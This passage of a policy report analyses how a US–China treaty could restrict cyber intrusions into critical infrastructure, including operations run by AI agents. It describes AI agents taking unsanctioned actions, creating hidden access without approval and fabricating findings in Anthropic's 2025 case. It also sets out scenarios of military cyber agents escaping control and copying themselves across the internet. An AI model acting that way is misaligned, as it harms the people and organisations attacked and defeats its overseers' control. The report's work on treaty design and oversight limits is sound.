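China has publicly denied responsibility. In April 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing. American officials were used to hearing such explanations from their Chinese counterparts, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

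At a meeting with Americans in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated that the Volt Typhoon intrusions were a result of American military support for Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, which described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans present still took them as a tacit admission. The Americans concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States out of joining a war over Taiwan.

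The account comes from unnamed people, and the many articles about the meeting repeat the *Journal*'s report, so they do not confirm it independently. Wang may also have been explaining why somebody would attack American infrastructure, without saying that his government had done so.

If the Americans understood him correctly, the exchange shows another problem with a purpose test. A government may hold access mainly as a threat and hope never to use it. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, likewise argue that China's hacking gives it leverage in peacetime as well as a means of disruption in war. Chinese lawyers could say that access held for deterrence shows no intention to sabotage, much as nuclear-armed states say they keep their weapons to prevent war. A purpose clause would therefore have to forbid access held "to disrupt or to threaten disruption", and an intention to threaten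 would be even harder to prove than an intention to disrupt.

### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the security company Dragos published an account of an intrusion at a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders, whom Dragos linked to Volt Typhoon, had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days in 2023. They took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The case supports the American argument about targets, because a town utility has few other secrets to steal.

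The most recent findings come from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecom company Lumen Technologies. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon has hidden behind constantly changing chains of hijacked routers and other devices since late 2023. The group could build a new chain in less than two minutes, and sessions lasted about four hours on average. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims and do not consider their count complete. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

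This is good evidence that the group carried on after the 2024 advisory, a US takedown of one of its networks and the Geneva meeting. It is weaker evidence of the group's purpose. The victims include water, rail and emergency services, but also telecom providers, defence contractors, universities and government bodies, which any intelligence service would want to spy on. An allied advisory in April 2026 named Volt Typhoon among groups that use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). A group can both spy and prepare for disruption, and investigators may be unable to tell which victims it chose for which reason.

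Volt Typhoon began before today's AI agents existed. But agents could take over the slow, repetitive work of renewing passwords and checking old access at hundreds of organisations, so a state may soon be able to pre-position itself in far more places with the same number of people.

Home routers are not on any list of critical infrastructure, so an access test would not cover hijacking them. Leaving this gap seems sensible, because so many state hackers work through other people's devices that closing it would come close to banning state hacking altogether.

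### China's accusation about its time service

China's Ministry of State Security published its accusation about the National Time Service Center on 19 October 2025. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, gives the ministry's chronology:

- From March 2022 the NSA took control of several employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and stole information from them.
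- From April 2023 it repeatedly entered the centre's computers with stolen passwords and explored the network.
- Between August 2023 and June 2024 it used 42 tools against internal networks and tried to get into the high-precision ground-based timing system.

The ministry accused the NSA of stealing state secrets and of trying to preposition itself in the timing system to "disable and sabotage" it, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. That system is a ground-based backup to China's satellite navigation. The ministry warned of possible power cuts and financial disruption but did not report any failure of the time signal.

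The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. The Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports that the US Embassy did not address it and spoke of Chinese hacking instead. China's national computer emergency response team published a technical analysis, but no private company or allied government backed the claim. The accusation therefore has less public corroboration than the American case against Volt Typhoon, but it is plausible because the centre also serves China's armed forces and would interest any foreign military. For the same reason, The Record doubts that the operation would necessarily have breached the UN norms.

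Police in Harbin had made a similar complaint six months earlier, when they put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list and accused them of repeated attacks on China's critical information infrastructure, according to Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

The Chinese argument about the time service closely resembles the American one about Volt Typhoon. Each government found, or says it found, intruders working towards a system whose failure would hurt civilians, and inferred from the choice of target that they were preparing for sabotage. An American who accepts only the inference about Volt Typhoon should be able to point to evidence that distinguishes the two cases. The strongest candidates are the number of Volt Typhoon's victims and the low intelligence value of many of them. The time service is a single centre with military customers,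 which makes it a much more ordinary target for spies.

### American operations in foreign networks

The United States has been fairly open about entering foreign networks. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy introduced the doctrine of "defend forward", under which American forces try to stop hostile operations at their source, often inside networks abroad. Cyber Command calls the constant contact with adversaries that this involves "persistent engagement". The Pentagon kept "defend forward" in its 2023 strategy.

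A team can defend forward without access to anyone's power grid, for example by disabling the servers a hacking group works from. But the 2018 strategy also said the department would prepare military cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or conflict. Preparing to attack a particular network usually means studying it from the inside, which an outsider could fairly call pre-positioning.

Some evidence suggests that the United States has done this to a power grid. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Cyber Command was placing potentially crippling malware in Russia's electricity system, partly as a warning and partly to be ready for a conflict. Donald Trump denied the story, but the newspaper said that National Security Council officials had raised no security objection to publishing it, which suggests that they did not mind Moscow reading it. Public evidence about American access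 to Chinese control systems is much thinner and consists mostly of Beijing's accusations.

Applying the three tests to these cases shows how much depends on the choice between them.

| Case | Effect test | Access test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon in a water company's office network | Allowed | Forbidden only if the rule protects office systems | Forbidden if the victim can prove planned sabotage |
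| Volt Typhoon in a control system | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the victim can prove planned sabotage |
| Salt Typhoon reading officials' messages | Allowed | Forbidden only if the rule protects telecom networks | Allowed |
| Alleged NSA intrusion at the time centre | Allowed | Forbidden only if the rule protects the centre | Disputed |
| Reported US malware in Russia's grid | Allowed until used | Forbidden if it is in control systems | Forbidden if the victim can prove planned sabotage |
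| A spy's software crashes a pump by accident | Forbidden, unless the rule requires intent | Forbidden | Allowed |

The effect test allows every reported intrusion in the table. The purpose test forbids those that governments most resent, but applying it requires an argument over evidence, which the accused state can prolong for years. Only the access test could settle such cases on technical facts, if the drafter chooses the protected systems well.

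### Tolerating espionage, but not everywhere

Both governments would immediately violate a ban on all cyber espionage, because they depend on it to follow each other's military plans, technology and negotiating positions. States do not usually treat spying on military capabilities as a breach of international law, although The Record notes some ambiguity about the UN Charter. The realistic course is to tolerate espionage in general but forbid entry, for any reason, into NC3 and into operational technology that supplies essential services.

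The main argument for banning intrusions into operational technology, even for spying, is that states would lose little intelligence. The settings of a pump or a breaker reveal almost nothing about a government's intentions. Most of what an intruder can learn there is how to make the equipment fail, so a state that gives up this access mainly gives up a means of attack. NC3 holds far more valuable secrets, so the argument for banning intrusions there is that they are too dangerous, since the defender may mistake spying for the start of an attack.

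A rule based on location would also leave most of "defend forward" intact. American teams could still enter a Chinese hacking group's servers, unless those servers controlled a power station or belonged to NC3. China could still read a defence contractor's e-mail. Each government would have to give up the kind of access it accuses the other of having, which makes the exchange look more balanced than many proposals in this field. Whether it is balanced depends on how much access each government has now, which neither will disclose.

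The treaty can list the forbidden acts and add that its silence on other acts does not approve them. Drafters should not include a clause tolerating espionage. Washington acknowledges that it spies and has laws to govern its agencies, but Beijing does not publicly admit to foreign espionage and could hardly sign a clause that allowed both parties to continue it.

A ban on entering operational technology would have missed most of what the American agencies reported in 2024, because they found the hacking group Volt Typhoon mainly in office systems. The group could wait there, within reach of the industrial controls, without violating the ban. In some cases it had already stolen passwords that would have let it access those controls.

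One solution is to extend the protection to any computer or account from which someone can operate the equipment. This would cover an engineer's laptop but not one in the billing department. The rule would also forbid copying a password database that included passwords for control systems. It should apply even if the intruder didn't know the passwords were there until after opening the file.

A simpler rule would forbid entry into any network of a company that supplies power or water to the public. Intelligence services would lose some useful information, such as which military bases are using more electricity than usual, but nothing comparable to what they get from telecom networks. Their officers could follow the rule without a map of the victim's computers. The access test seems worth the lost intelligence for these suppliers and for NC3. For telecommunications, banks and government offices,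 where espionage is most valuable, the two governments would probably accept no more than an effect test.

This division would not prohibit spying on the phones and office computers of staff at China's time service, although the effect test would forbid any disruption of the time signal. If Beijing wanted to keep intruders out of the timing system itself, negotiators would have to name that system in the treaty. Washington might ask for the same protection for the US Naval Observatory, which has a similar role.

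### Can spying on nuclear systems reassure?

The main objection to banning all entry into NC3 is that spying on these systems can help prevent a war. Suppose satellite pictures show Chinese mobile missiles leaving their bases. China may be preparing to fire them or merely hiding them from an attack. An American agency with access to China's command network might see that no one had ordered a launch, which would give the president reason to wait.

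Acton takes this defensive motive seriously. He wrote in 2020 that no practical group of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place all the time, whereas software inside a network might report continuously. Governments have since launched many more satellites, which narrows this difference, but a photograph still cannot show what orders a missile crew has received.

However, only the side that is spying is reassured. If the other side discovers the software, it learns for certain that at least some of its defences have failed. Acton contrasts this with hiding weapons from satellites, where a state usually cannot tell that its camouflage has failed until someone attacks the weapons. China would be especially likely to see the spying as preparation for an attack on its missiles. Washington is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might take Chinese spying as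 a sign that China was about to use nuclear weapons.

The reassurance may also be false. A state that finds an intruder's software can leave it in place and feed it misleading information, including a report that no one has ordered a launch. A president who knew this would want other evidence before relying on the report, so the access would be least useful in the situation that is supposed to justify it.

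In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that each used to check the other's compliance. A modern agreement could combine a similar promise about observation satellites with a ban on entering NC3. Satellite observation would partly replace the intelligence each side gave up by staying out of the other's NC3. This arrangement would probably suit the United States better than China, which relies more on secrecy, so Beijing might want something in return.

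Kier and colleagues raise a different objection to a complete ban, which is that it would forbid a state to stop a nuclear attack through cyberspace even if the state were certain the attack was coming. They too prefer a promise that such operations will require approval by the head of state or government.

Few leaders would obey a treaty in that situation. But the leader would need a working way into the enemy's command network, and someone would almost certainly have had to prepare it long before the crisis. An exception for emergencies would therefore permit years of peacetime intrusion for an option that might never be used and might not work. If governments insisted on keeping the option, the treaty should at least require the leader to approve the first entry into the network, because that is the step the other side is likely to discover.

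## Deciding when AI use brings an operation under the ban

If a treaty already forbids blacking out a city through the grid's computers, whether the attacker used AI seems irrelevant. Hospital patients are in the same danger whether a person or an AI agent opened the breakers. A ban that mentions AI lets a government argue that it may carry out the same attack without AI, and makes the victim prove what kind of software the attacker used.

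British officials' descriptions of the threat support this objection. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said on 3 November that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, although the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

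### What AI adds to an attack

Supporters of a separate AI rule can answer that AI makes attacks faster, lets a state attack more targets at once, makes attacks more likely to spread, and may leave nobody able to call them off. Only the last clearly justifies a separate rule.

Fast attacks leave governments less time to consult each other, but software can be just as fast without AI. Dubber and Lazar point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that copied themselves around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to what it found. The speed of an attack is a good reason to have a quick-response incident channel, whatever software the attacker used.

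Scale doesn't require a rule about AI either. If a treaty forbids breaking into a power company's controls, a state that breaks into thirty companies has violated it thirty times. Scale is more of a problem for acts that the treaty permits. A government might tolerate foreign spies in the office networks of a few telecom companies but not in all of them, and AI agents could make the larger operation practical. A limit on the number of intrusions would address this without mentioning AI.

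NotPetya also shows that an attack can spread far beyond its intended victims without AI. It began in Ukraine and disrupted companies elsewhere, such as the Danish shipping group Maersk. A duty to contain malware should therefore apply to every program that can spread by itself. An AI agent is somewhat harder to contain because it can find routes its developers never thought of, so testing is less useful for predicting where it will spread.

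This unpredictability makes the absence of a human serious. Nobody can recall a program like NotPetya after its release, but the people who wrote it decided what it would do. An agent could break the treaty without anyone in the government deciding to. Suppose an officer sends an agent to steal documents from a ministry, which the treaty allows, and the agent works out that the easiest way in is through the controls of the power company that supplies the building. Something like this is a realistic worry, since AISI discovered in July 2026 that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one British test.

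An ordinary ban prohibits an officer from ordering an attack on a power company, but does not require the officer to make sure that an AI agent stays out of the company's systems. A treaty could close this gap by forbidding certain acts against protected systems, whatever the means used, and by requiring human control over AI agents in operations it otherwise allows.

Governments may reject that combination because the first rule would also make them give up operations run by people. A ban limited to AI would restrict less and is closer to what the two countries have already discussed. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, with unofficial talks to work out which ones. Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also proposes breaking nuclear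 systems and conflict scenarios into separate decisions so that the two sides can look for red lines they both accept. He does not speak for the Chinese government, but his proposal suggests that an AI-specific rule could at least be discussed in China.

A ban limited to AI would be easier to agree on, but it would not cover serious operations carried out without AI. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had no AI agents, and neither did Volt Typhoon when it began hiding in American networks.

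### Four possible triggers

If negotiators want coverage to depend on AI use, they need a trigger, meaning a condition that brings an operation under the ban. The trigger could be any AI contribution, AI carrying out a named step such as exploitation, or AI choosing targets or effects without human approval. Alternatively, the ban could apply regardless of the means used. The table applies all four options to operations that end in a blackout.

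| Trigger | AI drafts code, which a person checks and runs | AI ranks possible targets, and an officer picks one | An officer names a power company and asks for a blackout, and an agent does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI contribution | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI carries out exploitation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI chooses targets or effects without human approval | Not covered | Not covered, if the officer really decides | Not covered, if the officer's order counts as approval |
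| Means ignored | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A rule triggered by any AI contribution would cover a hacker who used a chatbot to translate one e-mail. Because so many programmers now use AI, the rule would reach nearly every operation, much like a rule that ignored the means used. An accused state could also easily defend itself by denying that it used AI. The victim's records show the commands that reached its computers, but these may look the same whether a person or a model composed them. If a military runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company will have records of that use either.

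Naming a step is more precise, and investigators may find some evidence of it, such as commands arriving faster than anyone could type. That evidence is weak because ordinary scanning software is fast too. A team could also easily avoid the rule by letting an agent do everything before and after exploitation and having an officer press a key in between. The target-ranking case shows that AI can make the most important choice in an operation without carrying out any step on the victim's network. Adding "target selection" to the named steps would help, but the ban might then cover a military analyst's search software.

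A trigger based on who chooses the target and the effect is closest to the rule that Bessent described after Shenzhen. It focuses on the decisions that matter most, so it does not cover coding assistants. Its weakness is the word "target", which could mean a country's energy industry, one company or a single computer. If an officer names the company and an AI agent decides which of its substations to shut down, either could be said to have chosen the target.

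A rule that applies regardless of the means gives the same result in all three cases, and investigators never have to find out whether AI was used. It is clearly the best of the four options for the protected systems. The choice among the other three matters if governments reject this rule, or if they add a separate duty to control agents in permitted operations.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

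Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that could fall inside or outside the ban, depending on what kind of AI use triggers it. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

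Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, and the company's account shows who decided what.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which organisations to attack | People |
| Which systems inside them looked valuable | Claude |
| Whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation | People, after reading Claude's findings |
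| Which stolen passwords to try on which systems | Claude, after people had approved using them |
| Whether to enter especially sensitive systems | People |
| Which stolen data to keep | People, after Claude had sorted it |

The operation Anthropic described was autonomous if the trigger is AI carrying out certain named steps, because Claude carried out the exploitation. It was only AI-assisted if the trigger is AI choosing the targets and effects, since people chose the organisations, approved the break-ins and decided what to keep. A Chinese lawyer could accept every fact in Anthropic's account and still argue that the group had complied with a rule requiring human approval of targets and effects. An American lawyer could reply that each computer was a separate target, and that Claude had picked most of them.

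Anthropic's example of a database theft makes the second reading more attractive. Claude worked for two to six hours, downloading the data and creating a hidden account for getting back in, before a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If the database had belonged to a power company's control system, the hidden account would have been pre-positioning, but the example shows no separate human decision to create it.

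Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work would be a poor basis for a legal threshold. The company inferred it from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, and other measures give different results. In its two worked examples, people spent about 1 to 14 percent of the total working time, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. Their share would be far smaller if measured by number of actions. It might be more than half if measured by importance, because nothing would have happened if they had not picked the victims.

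Several security specialists doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic reported. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

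Beaumont's criticism is the most damaging. Without the traces or Claude's records, outsiders cannot check who did what, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful. But the company also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work. It would probably have left that out if the report were purely marketing. Tentler's doubt about what models can do looks much weaker after a year of further tests, though those tests cannot confirm what happened in September 2025.

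In any case, the dispute should concern drafters. Experts still disagreed about how much the AI had done by itself after the company that ran the model published a detailed account. Two hostile governments with less evidence would be even less likely to agree.

### How far models could carry an intrusion alone in 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a company and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that the company attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they got further through the attacks when given more computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

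No model had completed both ranges until May 2026, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had done so. Both ranges were easy in important ways, since the networks had no defenders and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

AISI built Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through, in response to this progress. It spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zero Energy has separate networks for offices, administrators and researchers. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research network.

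A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. The table includes its results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the models faced | Results |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | Undefended company network, 32 steps, access already given | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | Undefended industrial control system, 7 steps, access already given | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
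| FrontierCyber | Real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy, 30% of medium and 39% of hard challenges, and none of the hardest group |
| Zero Energy | Well-secured company network with automated protection and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A government could therefore afford to run hundreds of such attempts at once.

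Real networks would be harder to attack in some respects. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reservations about the test. The range had no active defenders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range was small and used no cloud services, though it also had none of the forgotten old equipment that often lets attackers in.

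These tests are strong evidence that models can carry out long intrusions alone, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against alert defenders. For power grids, the most relevant result is still the three successes out of ten on Cooling Tower, a small sample from an undefended system. Newer models would probably do better. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the two leading models of that spring then beat the trend. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the title of its *Cyber chief* (2026). Drafters should therefore avoid any definition that depends on what AI cannot yet do, because the treaty could be out of date before either government ratified it.

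Zero Energy also shows a problem with the trigger based on targets and effects. The models had no human help, but AISI had chosen both the network and the objective. A military that did the same to a real company could say that a human had approved the target and the effect, so even one of the most independent AI intrusions on record would count as assisted.

### Military AI cyber agents

In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar defined military AI cyber agents as "fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations". These agents are autonomous because they do the planning. In Dubber and Lazar's example, a state gives the agent an order such as "disrupt elections in country X", and the agent works out how. But "fully autonomous" sounds as if no human takes part, and a government could escape a ban in those terms by adding a single approval.

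OpenAI uses a similar idea to decide when a model's cyber abilities are "Critical". One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI's standard classifies models, not operations, but a treaty could adapt it to judge operations by how much a human had specified instead of whether a human was present. For example, the high-level goal "black out the capital" leaves the agent much more to decide than an order to open twelve particular breakers at a particular time.

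Dubber and Lazar argue that such agents could cause a catastrophe even without superhuman intelligence. They reason that AI tools could already help at every stage of an attack, so building an agent mostly required combining them. Governments have motives to do this and to deploy the resulting agent before testing it properly. Threatening infrastructure gives them leverage, and small states without nuclear weapons may want an automatic means of retaliation. If an agent escaped control, it could copy itself across the internet and split its model among many machines, so shutting down one machine would not stop it.

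The technical part of the argument has held up well. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar acknowledged that there was no public evidence of anyone using a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and that the weakest link was the final stage of an attack, when the agent must decide what to do with its access. Since then, models have completed whole attacks in AISI's cyber ranges. The models were given the final goal, however, so their ability to choose one in a messy real conflict is less well tested.

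The argument about motives is less certain. A government that threatens an enemy's grid wants to be able to stop if the enemy gives in, so an agent it can't recall would make the threat less useful. Such an agent might also damage the government's own networks or those of its allies. These are good reasons to build agents with limits, but they might not persuade a government that expected to lose a war quickly, or one that wanted automatic retaliation in case its leaders were killed.

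Escape and survival are the most speculative part. Dubber and Lazar accept that a model split among distant machines would be slow and need a lot of communication, but they regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve within a few years. They reply to the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving by pointing out that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without timely detection. This shows that someone could copy a model unnoticed, but running it is harder to hide because a capable model needs expensive processors whose owners may notice that they are busy. This would be less of an obstacle for smaller models.

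Dubber and Lazar also doubt that a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, a state cannot show its exploits to an inspector without making them useless, and stolen tools spread quickly. They fear that a ban would not stop criminals or rogue states and might make defenders complacent. Most of these objections count against a ban on building such agents. A commitment to limit their use could still be worthwhile even if criminals ignored it, just as rules for naval officers are useful even though pirates ignore them. Compliance would be hard to check in either case.

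### When one approval covers thousands of actions

Anthropic recorded several operations per second at the busiest times of the 2025 campaign. At two per second, an agent performs 7,200 operations in an hour, and a person who spent ten seconds reviewing each would need 20 hours. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. If the agent had kept up two operations per second for four hours, a person reviewing them for ten minutes would have had about a fiftieth of a second for each.

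So the person cannot have meaningfully approved the actions. They approved the next stage after reading a summary written by the same system that was requesting permission to continue. Since Claude sometimes invented results, a reviewer might have approved an operation based on false information. An officer who reads that a server belongs to an arms manufacturer, when it belongs to a hospital, has still been "involved", but may have had no way to discover the mistake in ten minutes.

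Approval also comes too early, because the person who approves an agent's mission often doesn't know which computers it will enter. Finding them is part of the agent's job. A pilot ordered to attack a bridge, by contrast, knows roughly what the bomb will do when the order arrives. Requiring approval for every action would solve this but remove most of the reason for using an agent, and no military is likely to agree to it. A more practical rule would let the agent act freely within limits a person sets in advance and require it to stop when it reaches them.

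### What an approval would have to cover

Four limits seem necessary: the target, the effect, the duration and the means of stopping. The wording of an order would show whether it met the standard.

| Limit | An order that would count | An order that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The office network of a named company | The enemy's energy sector |
| Effect | Copy maintenance records and change nothing | Gain useful access |
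| Duration | Stop at 06:00 tomorrow without waiting for instructions | Continue until finished |
| Means of stopping | A named officer can halt the agent within a minute, and it halts if it loses contact | Operators will monitor progress |

The target should be an organisation and a part of its network, because an officer can usually identify these in advance. The agent should need a new approval to go through another organisation's computers. Ownership is sometimes unclear, especially on rented cloud servers, so the rule should exclude from the target any system whose owner the agent can't identify. This would slow some operations, but it would have kept the agent in the earlier example from entering the power company's network on its way to the ministry.

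Each effect, whether reading, copying, keeping hidden access, altering data or disrupting a service, should need explicit permission. Otherwise an order to "gain access" could become permission to stay for years. An order to disrupt something should also set an upper limit, such as one air base and no civilian customers. The officer may misjudge what will happen, but having to write down a limit at least makes someone think about the effects beforehand.

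A time limit on each approval makes a person review the operation before the situation has changed too much. AISI's results suggest that 24 hours would be practical, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have fitted within one approval and GPT-6 Astra's would have needed one renewal. Intelligence services would object that they often watch a network for months. They could renew the approval every day, but this would achieve very little if officers granted renewals within seconds. For spying that only reads and copies data, a longer period with a proper review might work better.

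Stopping an agent is the hardest requirement to meet. Some important networks have no internet connection, so an agent inside one cannot receive an order to halt. The only reliable safeguard there is an expiry date built into the software. Stuxnet, which contained no AI, was written to stop spreading on 24 June 2012 and to check for particular industrial equipment before doing damage. It still reached about 100,000 computers, most of them unrelated to Iran's centrifuges, so limits on effect and duration do not make up for a missing limit on where the software may spread.

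Stopping an agent abruptly can also be dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through switching a grid might leave the equipment in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The approval should therefore state how the agent will withdraw, and someone should first test the withdrawal on a copy of the system.

None of these limits should turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. If the treaty protects a city's grid in peacetime, a detailed order to black it out for two hours is still a violation. The standard would apply to operations that the treaty allows, such as spying on a defence contractor or attacking a military network during a war. If governments refused a ban that applied regardless of the means used, they could instead use this standard to define "approval" in a rule about AI choosing targets and effects. That treaty would be much weaker, because a careful officer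 could approve almost any attack, but it would at least rule out an order such as "black out the capital" with no further human decisions.

The 2025 campaign would probably have failed the standard, even though people named each target organisation and approved several stages. In the database example, Claude seems to have created hidden access without specific permission. Anthropic's account mentions no time limit and no arrangement for halting the agents, but the company interrupted the campaign by banning accounts as it found them over ten days. A state running its own copy of an open-weight model would need its own way to stop the agents.

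## Exempting defence, vulnerability research and testing

A hospital that pays a security company to break into its network is protecting its patients, even though the company's AI agent may do exactly what an attacker's would. A ban on entering protected systems therefore needs exemptions for defenders. But intelligence services can describe much of their work as defence, so a loosely worded exemption could permit most of what the ban forbids.

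### Why defenders and attackers use the same AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company's researchers use it to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It then writes a report with a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that the flaw is real.

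One such search covered OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. A thousand attempts cost less than $20,000 and found dozens of flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an outsider crash any affected machine. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. An attacker could have run the same search and used that flaw to crash firewalls.

Training a model only for defence probably won't prevent it from gaining offensive abilities. Mythos Preview can write exploits even though Anthropic did not specifically train it to. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but concede that attackers could benefit more at first.

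### Finding, proving, keeping and using a flaw

Drafters can separate four acts that people often lump together as hacking.

| Act | Why a defender does it | Why an attacker does it | Should the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | To repair it | To get into a system | No |
| Proving that someone could exploit it | To confirm that it is real and decide how urgent it is | To have a working tool | No, if done on one's own copy |
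| Keeping it secret | To give the maker time to repair it | To stop the maker from repairing it | No |
| Using it on someone else's system | To test the system at the owner's request | To spy or sabotage | Yes, if the system is protected and no exemption applies |

Honest researchers often need an exploit as well as the flaw they have found, because software maintainers receive many reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and can be used to cause harm. It can also show that several minor flaws are dangerous in combination, which helps a company decide what to repair first.

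Attackers and defenders both keep software flaws secret, so secrecy alone isn't enough to tell them apart. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so the company withheld the details. For some of them it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew. It promised to release the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. A spy agency would also keep flaws secret, but it would not report them to the maker.

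Even a repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with flaws that makers had disclosed but many users had not repaired. Mythos Preview produced its first proof-of-concept exploit for a flaw in the core of Microsoft Windows within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A hospital may take weeks to install the same repair, because it has to check that its medical equipment will still work. A treaty that required states to publish every flaw immediately could therefore leave some patients less safe.

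Where a researcher demonstrates a flaw matters more than what the demonstration shows. Demonstrating it on a purchased copy of the equipment endangers nobody, but doing so on a power company's live controls means exploiting the flaw on someone else's system, and could accidentally cause a blackout.

### The Wassenaar control on "intrusion software"

Governments have tried to regulate hacking tools without hindering defenders, and their first attempt, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, went badly. The Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. Each member applies the controls through its own law, and exporters must obtain a licence.

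That year, after reports that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to repressive governments, Britain and France persuaded the group to add tools connected with "intrusion software". The drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies, according to Just Security.

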